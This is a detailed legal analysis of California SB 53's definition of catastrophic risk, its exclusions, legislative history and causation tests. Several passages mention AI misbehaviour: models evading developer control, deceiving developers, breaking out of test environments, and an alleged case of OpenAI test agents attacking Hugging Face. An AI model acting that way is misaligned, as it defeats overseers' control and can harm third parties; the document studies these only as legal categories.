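# Exclusions and causation limits in California SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

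## What SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk, and what depends on the definition

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute about the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored it. The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It was the first state law aimed specifically at these models, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

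The act requires companies to write down, publish and report how they handle "catastrophic risk". It defines the term narrowly, and most of its safety duties depend on that definition, so a grave danger can fall outside those duties.

### Who falls under the act, and what they owe

Coverage under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends first on the model. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

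Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, giving facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

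None of this amounts to a safety standard, because the act sets no level of risk that a model must stay below and no test that it must pass before release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis available to legislators in the last days before the vote, described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. The duty to comply with one's own framework goes beyond disclosure, but the company writes the framework. A company that set a lax threshold, published it and kept to it would be hard to fault under the act.

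Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, according to the full text in the legislation archive AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, has a legal duty to report incidents and to make no false statements about catastrophic risk but, oddly, faces no civil penalty under the act if it breaches either duty.

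### The definition, condition by condition

The definition stands in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code. It consists of one very long sentence and a list of exclusions. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material". The term describes a risk and not an event, so it can apply before anybody has come to harm. The act gives no probability at which a risk becomes material.
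2. It comes from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model that never leaves the company's servers can therefore pose a catastrophic risk.
3. That activity will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is large enough: either "more than 50 people" die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from "a single incident".
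6. In that incident the frontier model does one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
7. The risk does not come from an excluded source. The excluded sources are information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model; lawful activity of the federal government; and harm that a model caused in combination with other software without materially contributing to it.

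The definition requires more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, though the wording could be clearer. Property includes intangible property, which matters for stolen data or code, but a separate section excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares.

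Because the conditions are cumulative, a risk can be very bad on one of them and still drop out on another. Suppose that a chatbot gives subtly wrong medical advice and a thousand people die over two years. The number is twenty times what the act requires, but there is no single incident and the chatbot has done none of the three listed things. Now suppose that a model coaches somebody through making a toxic gas, and the worst that could foreseeably follow is forty people in hospital. The behaviour is on the list and the harm is too small. (A developer could not stop at the forty, of course. It would have to consider what a more ambitious user might do with the same help.)

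Summaries of the law often lose this structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the large-scale harm and the three behaviours as four alternatives joined by "or", and puts the threshold at "50 or more". A CalMatters story on Jefferson Public Radio's site, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), likewise lists 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, and $1 billion in theft or damage as separate triggers. Under the statute, expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could hurt only a few people is not a catastrophic risk, but under these summaries it would be. The Assembly committee opens with a short version of the definition that leaves out serious injuries and the list of behaviours, though it later quotes the definition in full.

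The exclusions in the seventh condition remove sources of risk without exempting any model. A model whose chemistry answers only repeat what is in textbooks remains a frontier model, and its developer still has to assess what the model might do in a computer network.

### The terms without a definition

Section 22757.11 defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "model weight", but it does not define several of the words that matter most in the definition of catastrophic risk.

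The act does not say which expert sets the standard for "expert-level assistance", or whether the test is the quality of the model's answers or what a user manages to do with them. "Cyberattack" might mean anything from an unauthorised login to the shutdown of a power grid. It is unclear whether "meaningful human oversight" includes starting an AI agent on a task in the evening and reading the log the next morning. "Evading the control" of a developer could require an intention to escape, or could cover a model that breaks out of its test environment because that was the quickest way to finish the task. It is also unclear whether "publicly accessible" covers paywalled journals, university libraries and invitation-only forums. The act does not define "single incident", "serious injury", "substantially similar" or either use of "material".

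The act's one general instruction to courts is that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The purposes in the Legislature's findings are mostly transparency and early warning, which supports reading the listed behaviours broadly and the exclusions narrowly. But a developer's lawyers could answer that the Legislature wrote the exclusions to limit what counts as a catastrophic risk.

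Agencies can do little to fill the gaps in the definition. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the Legislature, but this review does not cover "catastrophic risk". Cal OES may adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's, but the act gives it no power to define the term. Until a court or the Legislature intervenes, developers decide in their frameworks what "expert-level" means in practice.

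### What turns on the definition

The published framework depends most directly on the definition, because the act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the measures it takes when a model crosses them, its use of outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. It may leave out any danger that falls outside the definition, and the Attorney General could not penalise it for doing so, though many companies write about more than the law requires.

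The same goes for the transparency report that accompanies a new model. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, which doesn't have to address catastrophic risk.

Large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what the state learns from these summaries. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so the public learns nothing from them directly.

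SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A false claim about a lesser danger does not breach this rule, but it might breach another, since the act leaves duties under other laws in place and also prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks.

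The duty to report incidents depends only partly on the definition. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident refer to catastrophic risk. One is harm from such a risk that has come to pass, and the other is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk. The other two kinds require death or bodily injury. CalMatters called this a high bar. Its article *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel Newsom convened has since proposed wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, but legislators do not return to Sacramento until 7 December.

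SB 53's whistleblower protections have their own definition of catastrophic risk, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which the bill added. It repeats the main definition almost word for word, with the same numbers, the same three behaviours and the same exclusions, except that "foundation model" replaces "frontier model" throughout. The employer must still be a frontier developer, but the dangerous model can be any of its foundation models, including one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee may therefore be protected when warning about a small model that the company's published framework need not mention.

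SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The act also protects these employees when they disclose a violation of its other duties, and they need not point to a catastrophic risk to qualify. In court, if the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Employees in other jobs rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

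### The developer judges first

In nearly every case, the developer is the first to decide whether a risk meets the conditions. It sets the thresholds and chooses the tests. It also decides whether a dangerous answer is already available elsewhere in similar form, and whether an event was a critical safety incident. A report to Cal OES must include the reasons the incident qualifies, but if the developer concludes that it doesn't qualify, the act requires neither a report nor reasons. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES is only required to review those from developers.

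This is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The extent of possible checking is disputed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Two further laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 create a framework for independent audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them and had chaired the committee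 that analysed SB 53, said that the state could not expect the industry to simply assess its own work.

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI suggests how much a company can know that the state does not. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Under SB 53, OpenAI is the first to judge whether any of those alleged events met the act's conditions. Bonta sued under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.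 Both laws are older than SB 53, and neither requires a billion-dollar harm. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had found.

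## Where the exclusions came from

Two of SB 53's three exclusions have forerunners in SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Both houses passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have gone much further than SB 53, requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut down their models, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term was the bill's equivalent of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53.

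### The wording of 2024

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the version sent to the governor, appears in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). It defines critical harm as any of four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model, roughly one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. The first is mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The second is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third is harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The fourth is other grave harms of comparable severity.

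Under the causal phrase, a model causes harm if it does the damage itself, for example by attacking a power grid, and enables harm if it gives a person the means, for example by explaining how to make a nerve agent. "Materially" qualifies only the enabling, presumably to exclude trivial help such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's notes. The bill's list of definitions does not include "materially."

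SB 1047 then took three things out of critical harm:

- Harm from a model's answers, where "an ordinary person" could reasonably have found the same information in public without using a covered model.
- Harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm.
- Harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

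SB 1047's ordinary-person standard made its exclusion for public information narrower than people often assumed. *My takes on SB 1047*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that a developer could still be liable for critical harm if its model provided public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably access. An obscure method in the specialist virology literature would be a likely case.

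It isn't clear when the exclusions entered the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June of that year, summarises critical harm without mentioning any exclusions and describes the risk as "causing or enabling" harm, without the word "materially". Because a summary can omit details, this is weak evidence that the exclusions and "materially" were both added that summer.

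In the passages of his SB 1047 veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored how and where people used them, and lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He then commissioned a group of experts to supply that evidence. The message doesn't seem to have addressed exclusions or causation limits.

### Marginal risk

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report's advice that policymakers deciding which risks to regulate should "center their calculus around the marginal risk", by which the group meant the risk beyond what society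 already lives with from earlier technologies such as search engines.

Suppose that 10 in 100 determined amateurs could complete some dangerous piece of laboratory work using a search engine and a library, and that 12 in 100 could do it if they also had a chatbot. The total risk is 12 in 100, but the chatbot's marginal contribution is 2 in 100. If the chatbot raised the figure to 60 in 100, its marginal contribution would be 50 in 100.

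This way of thinking leads naturally to an exclusion for public information, at least in easy cases. A model that only repeats what anybody could have found with a search adds almost no risk. But a model can add a lot of risk using only public facts, by picking the relevant ones out of thousands of papers, putting them in order and answering questions when the user gets stuck. The committee wrote that a search engine might lead somebody to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can "synthesize that information" and guide the user through making a new one. A blanket exclusion for anything built from public facts would leave out the danger that the committee used to justify the bill. Whether SB 53's exclusion does so depends on how courts read "substantially similar form".

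The working group's advice does fit another part of the present wording. SB 53 compares a model's output with sources "other than a foundation model", which is close to the group's comparison with prior technologies. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. SB 1047 was looser because it ruled out only covered models as the alternative source. A developer could have pointed to a smaller, freely downloadable AI model just under the threshold that gave the same answer.

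### From July to September 2025

The 8 July 2025 version of Wiener's new bill had no exclusions. It applied to every foundation model of a large developer and defined catastrophic risk using a separate term, "dangerous capability". The table compares the wording of the three texts.

| | SB 1047, enrolled September 2024 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm | Same as July |
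| Scale | Mass casualties or, except for CBRN weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Events that count together | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Model can "conduct or assist in" the attack | Model conducts the attack with no meaningful human oversight |
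| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from something other than a covered model | No exclusion | Excluded if publicly accessible in substantially similar form from something other than a foundation model |
| Other software | Excluded if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm | No exclusion | Excluded if the model did not materially contribute to the harm |
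| Federal government | No exclusion | No exclusion | Lawful activity excluded |

SB 1047's third exclusion covered harm that the developer's own conduct did not bring about. By July 2025, this exclusion had become a central requirement in SB 53's definition that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model materially contribute to the harm.

The July text let a developer leave whole models out of its safety protocol if they posed no material catastrophic risk, but the developer had to publish how it decided which ones to leave out. The September text dropped this provision because the act now covered only models above the computing threshold. It instead excluded certain sources of risk by law, and its list of what a framework must contain does not include how the developer applies those exclusions. A reader of a framework may therefore have no way to tell that the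 developer relied on an exclusion.

Some changes broadened the bill. At the 16 July hearing, the committee's amendments lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 and added a fifth kind of reportable incident, a model reaching one of its developer's danger thresholds for the first time. Only the lower threshold stayed in the bill.

The amendments of 5 September made the large cuts to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of 11 September, listed them as changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the independent audits planned for 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and added "various exemptions".

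The committee described the work on the definitions as "narrowing and refining", which understates the change. In July, a cyberattack counted if a model merely assisted in it, so the definition would have covered a criminal gang that steered a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. Since September, the model has to act with no meaningful human oversight, so the same attack probably falls outside the definition, whatever the damage. This change is not one of the three exclusions, but it may matter more than any of them. Replacing "scheme, or course of conduct" with a single incident similarly narrowed coverage of harm that builds up over a series of smaller events.

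The incident reporting requirements also narrowed. Under the July text, a developer had to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run the trained model), a loss of control that damaged only property, and any deception a model used to get around its controls outside a test designed to provoke it. The September text added the present conditions of injury or increased catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* contrasted this with New York's bill, under which events that had not yet led to harm could be reportable.

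### Who asked for what

The closest thing to an origin for the three exclusions is one sentence in an industry letter. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), in a coalition with technology trade associations, opposed the July bill unless the Legislature amended it. Their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, gave six examples of what the definition should exclude: blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, and "federation operation, publicly available data, nonmaterial contribution". "Federation operation" is presumably a slip for federal operations. If so, the three quoted items became the three exclusions seven weeks later.

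Legislators refused some of the coalition's other requests. They kept extortion and theft by false pretense in the definition, along with cyberattacks in their narrower form. But the coalition had also complained that listing a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct was contradictory, and that having separate terms for catastrophic risks and dangerous capabilities was confusing. Legislators resolved both complaints in the September text.

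This is good circumstantial evidence that the exclusions were a concession to the coalition, though it doesn't show who drafted them. Wiener's SB 1047 already had wording for two of them, and the exclusion for other software reads like a shortened version of the one in that bill.

The coalition made a marginal-risk argument, saying that the definition covered capabilities that existing software already offered. It said people could already use computers and the internet to disrupt critical infrastructure with ransomware. It asked for a definition limited to the unique risks of advanced AI and quoted the working group's sentence about search engines in support. The argument is fair against "assist in a cyberattack", since many ordinary tools do that, but weaker against the definition as a whole, which already required expert-level help for CBRN weapons.

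Chamber of Progress, another technology industry association, opposed the bill outright and called the definition vague. In its letter, it criticized the phrase "materially likely", which doesn't appear in the definition that the committee printed. Its more serious objection was to the category of models that evade human control, which stayed in the definition. It argued that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done". That would be a reason to drop the category from incident reports, but it is a poor reason to drop it from risk assessments, which are about things that haven't happened yet.

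After the September amendments, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) thanked Wiener for the improvements but still withheld their support. Most of their remaining objections concerned parts of the bill other than the definition of catastrophic risk. They said the revenue threshold would miss small developers of dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they objected to the million-dollar penalty for what might be a paperwork error. They also made one request that bears on causation, asking that the bill make clear that a developer has no obligations for a model that an unaffiliated party has substantially modified. The committee's account of the September text includes no such rule, so those cases fall under the general test of material contribution.

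The supporters said little about the exclusions. Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, backed the amended bill because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also warned that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. In its letter, it described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to mass casualties or substantial monetary damage, and left out the listed behaviours and the exclusions. It added that no major legislation was perfect, but did not identify any fault in the bill.

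The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a July letter, Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill put the working group's recommendations into effect and required little of companies beyond what they already did voluntarily. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis reprinted it in September, although the letter was outdated and still praised the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer", which the amendments had just removed. So the legislative analyses record no view from the sponsors on the exclusions.

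### Reasons missing from the record

The amendments went into print less than a week before the 11 September hearing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The short notice may explain why the committee analyses, which California courts can consult when a statute is ambiguous, contain very little about the exclusions.

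The exclusion for public information probably rests on marginal risk, though the committee never gave that as the reason. Its passage on marginal risk and search engines explains the definition as a whole, and almost the same passage appears in the July analysis, when the bill had no exclusions. Nobody in these documents explains why SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person was dropped, or what "substantially similar form" was meant to add. Without the reference to an ordinary person, information that only a specialist could find may count as public, which widens the exclusion, but requiring a similar form narrows it, because scattered facts may not resemble a finished set of instructions.

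The committee did not name the exclusion for other software among the exemptions in its list of the September changes. The request for it in the industry letter was two words, "nonmaterial contribution", with no separate argument. The exclusion may have seemed too obvious to need one, since the main definition already required a material contribution.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity is the least explained. It has no counterpart in SB 1047's definition of critical harm, it doesn't follow from the working group's advice on marginal risk, and the coalition that asked for it gave no reason. The committee reported the addition without explaining it. The closest thing to an explanation is a clause in the July text, under which the act would not apply where it strictly conflicted with a contract between a federal body and a large developer. A wish to avoid interfering with the federal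 government would explain both provisions, but the exclusion is much broader because it requires neither a contract nor a conflict.

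## Material contribution: the causal test and the exclusion for harm done with other software

SB 53 uses the material contribution test in both the main clause of the definition and the exclusion for harm done with other software, but doesn't explain it in either place. A developer nearly always has to apply the test, because its model would rarely harm anyone except through a person, a program or someone else's model.

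### What must contribute, and to what

In the main clause, it is the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model that contributes to the harm. The developer need not have done anything wrong. Storage is probably on the list because of theft. If a thief copies a model's weights from a company's badly protected server and uses the model in an attack, the company's storage of the weights helped make the attack possible.

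SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that releases a model for others to build on therefore has to consider what they might build. Lending the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing is not deployment, but it could still be "development" or "use", which the act does not define.

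The activity must contribute to the deaths, serious injuries or damage, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the three listed things. The wording doesn't expressly require the listed behaviour to cause the harm, although in any realistic case it will.

No court or regulator appears to have interpreted "materially contribute" in SB 53, and summaries of the act tend to replace the phrase. The law firm Goodwin (2025) writes of a risk that a developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the AI Safety Newsletter, uses "will result in". Both phrases seem to require a stronger causal link than the statute does. In a chemical attack, people make and release the gas, so it would be a stretch to say that the attack resulted from a company's decision to release a chatbot, but much easier to say that the decision contributed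 to it.

### What California courts mean by a cause

A judge who had to interpret "materially contribute" would have little to start from except tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Tort law has the most developed answers to the question of how much contribution is enough. SB 53 is not itself a tort statute, since it makes developers disclose their risks but does not make them pay victims. When Senator Wiener announced the July 2025 text, he ended one message with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

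Under the simplest test of causation, the "but for" test, conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California uses a broader test, under which the conduct must be a substantial factor in causing the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence restores the but-for test by stating that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when two independent forces were at work and either would have been enough to cause the harm, as when two fires meet and burn down a house that each would have destroyed alone.

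The Supreme Court of California adopted this formula for negligence cases generally in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), after a twelve-year-old who could not swim drowned on a trip to a lake with a friend's family. The fourteen-year-old friend pushed him out into deep water on a paddleboard, then climbed on and rocked it, and it tipped over. The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The court concluded that the old instruction had probably misled the jurors, because "proximate" suggests "nearest" and directs attention to whatever happened last.

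With AI too, distance from the harm does not settle causation under the substantial-factor test. The nearest cause of a chemical attack is the person who opens the canister. That person may have learned how from a model months before, and the developer released the model earlier still.

The court also warned against the opposite misuse, in which a defendant who was plainly a but-for cause argues that its part was too small to be "substantial". The Judicial Council of California quotes a later decision under which a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor, but one that plays only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part is not.

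If "materially contribute" means the same thing, the bar is low. Case law gives some support for this reading, since the Supreme Court of California quoted an appeal court that had described a cause as "a material element and a substantial factor". But the "conduct" in the jury instruction means a culpable act, and SB 53 has no fault requirement. If a woman's alarm clock fails and she is therefore on the road when an accident happens, the failure is part of the chain of events but not a legal cause. Training a model is a but-for cause of everything the model ever does, so under SB 53 the word "materially" has to exclude some of the causes that the fault requirement would exclude in a lawsuit.

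The bar in tort is also low partly because California divides damages by share of blame, so a small contributor pays a small part. That reason doesn't carry over to SB 53, which has no damages to divide. But the act's main duties are to assess risks and write about them, and an unnecessary assessment costs far less than damages for somebody else's crime. That is also a fair argument for a low bar, and probably the better one given the act's purposes.

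### Harm that has not happened yet

Courts applying tort doctrines assess causation after an injury has occurred, whereas SB 53 requires assessing in advance the risk that the developer's activity "will" contribute to one, which changes the calculation.

Suppose the chance that some group carries out a chemical attack with more than 50 victims is 2 in 1,000 in any year. After a company releases a new model, the chance rises to 3 in 1,000, because some groups that would have failed now succeed. Suppose also that every group uses the model, including those that would have succeeded without it.

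If an attack happens, there is a 1 in 3 chance that it would not have happened without the model. A victim who sued the developer on a but-for theory would lose on these figures, because a plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. The victim could win on the figures alone only if the model more than doubled the risk, to above 4 in 1,000.

A developer applying SB 53 could estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000, counting only attacks that would not happen without the model, or at 3 in 1,000, counting every attack to which the model gives real help. The lower figure fits the California working group's advice to focus on marginal risk. The higher figure fits the statute's wording better, because something can contribute to a result without being necessary for it.

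The exclusion for public information also supports the higher figure. If "materially contribute" already subtracted whatever people could do without the model, the Legislature would hardly have needed a separate exclusion for information they could find elsewhere. The exclusion also does not let a developer point to a rival's chatbot as the alternative source, whereas a strict but-for test would, because an attacker without one chatbot would probably have used another.

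California tort law comes closest to a test of risk in its asbestos cases. Doctors cannot tell which company's fibres started a tumour, so in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997) the Supreme Court of California held that plaintiffs need only show that exposure to the defendant's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in causing or contributing to their risk of cancer. Whether a product counts depends on what it added to the total dose. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) turns this rule into a jury instruction and collects later decisions.

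By analogy, a model could count as a material contribution by adding to an attacker's competence, alongside textbooks, forums and other chatbots, without anyone having to show which answer made the difference. The limits also carry over. One later decision held that a worker's mere presence at a site with asbestos is not enough, so merely having a chatbot open during an attack shouldn't be enough either.

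The analogy to asbestos cases is limited. The Judicial Council of California tells judges to give the instruction only for disease from asbestos. An asbestos plaintiff is also already ill, so only the cause is uncertain, whereas a developer assessing a model before release is uncertain about both the cause and whether there will be any victims.

### "Foreseeable and material"

The definition also uses "material" earlier, to describe the risk itself, and a catastrophic risk requires both a material risk and a material contribution. If a model would be decisive in an attack that has almost no chance of happening, its contribution is large but the risk is negligible. If a ransomware gang is nearly certain to strike but uses a model only to correct the grammar of its demands, the risk is large but the model's contribution is trivial.

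How likely a risk must be before it is material is anybody's guess. The act's findings offer a hint, because they mention developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". If scale counts as well as probability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten thousand deaths could be material even though the same chance of 51 injuries is not. (The expected toll is ten deaths in the first case and about a twentieth of one injury in the second.)

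The word "foreseeable" leaves open whose foresight counts. In tort law, the test is normally what a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have foreseen. A company might argue that it could not assess a danger its own staff never thought of, but that reading would reward companies for not looking. Foreseeable harm can also pass through other people. In a 2016 decision that the Judicial Council of California quotes, the state's Supreme Court held that employers must take reasonable care to prevent workers from carrying asbestos home on their clothes, but that they owe this duty only to members of the worker's household. A California court might likewise accept that a model's harm is foreseeable through several intermediaries and still limit how indirect that harm can be.

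### Three attacks, ninety victims

The harm must also arise from "a single incident". Suppose a man makes a toxic gas with step-by-step help from a model and releases it on three commuter trains, a month apart, seriously injuring 30 people each time. The threshold is more than 50 victims, so the 90 injuries qualify only if the three attacks count as one incident.

The act gives no rule for counting incidents. A court would find three if it went by time and place, but might find one if it went by common cause, since the same man used the same gas under the same plan. The July text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, would have avoided this problem because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed those words in September, and a developer could argue that they meant to leave such a series out. An opponent could reply that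 industry groups had called the old phrase contradictory and that legislators were only removing the contradiction. But legislators could have done that by keeping the wider words instead of the narrow ones.

Small changes in the facts could change the answer:

- If the man releases the gas on all three trains within ten minutes, most people would call it one incident.
- If three strangers in three countries get the same help from the same model, there are three incidents on almost any reading, although the weakness in the model is identical.
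- If an AI agent breaks into three companies in one uninterrupted run, a court could count one run or three break-ins. With losses of $400 million at each company, the total of $1.2 billion passes the threshold only if there was one incident.

The rule matters less before a release than after it. A developer assessing a model before release has to ask whether someone with the model's help could seriously injure more than 50 people at once, and a gas that injures 30 people in one carriage could injure 60 in a fuller one. But after the three attacks, the developer has to report harm from a catastrophic risk only if that risk has come to pass. It could answer that the risk in question was one attack with more than 50 victims, and that no such attack took place.

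### Reading the exclusion for other software

The third exclusion covers harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Goodwin describes the exclusion as harm to which the model did not materially contribute, without mentioning other software.

The phrase "in combination with other software" narrows the exclusion less than one might expect. A model's weights are a file of numbers until other programs turn them into answers, so read literally, every harm a model does is harm in combination with other software. The phrase doesn't cover combinations with things that aren't software. If a person makes a toxin with a model's instructions and laboratory glassware, the developer can't use this exclusion and has to argue under the main clause that the model's part was trivial.

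The wording is also odd because it describes harm that a model caused but did not materially contribute to. The simplest explanation is that the drafters meant harm caused by the combination as a whole, and added the exclusion to reassure companies that a model's mere presence in the system would not count against them. On this reading, the exclusion is a clarification, since the main clause would not have covered the excluded harm anyway.

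However, courts generally try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, because they assume that legislators do not add words without a purpose. If the exclusion has an effect of its own, there seem to be two possibilities.

One effect of the exclusion is to change whose contribution matters. Under the main clause, the developer's activity must contribute to the harm, whereas the exclusion applies unless the model itself contributed. Suppose a company sells a control system for chemical plants that combines its model with an ordinary program for operating the valves. The model evades the company's restrictions, which is one of the listed behaviours, but does nothing else. The valve program has a coding error unrelated to the model, and it floods the plant with gas and injures sixty workers. Someone could argue that deploying the system contributed to the injuries and that the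 incident involved a model evading control. The exclusion would defeat that argument because the model contributed nothing to the injuries, so the exclusion does have an effect of its own, though a very small one.

If a model can cause harm without materially contributing to it, then "materially" must require more than being a cause. In tort, a very minor cause is still a substantial factor, so if a court borrowed the tort standard, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. A developer's lawyer would argue that the court must therefore set a higher standard. The same words appear in the main clause, and courts usually give a repeated phrase the same meaning, so the higher standard would apply there too. The software exclusion could then narrow the whole definition, including the part about CBRN weapons.

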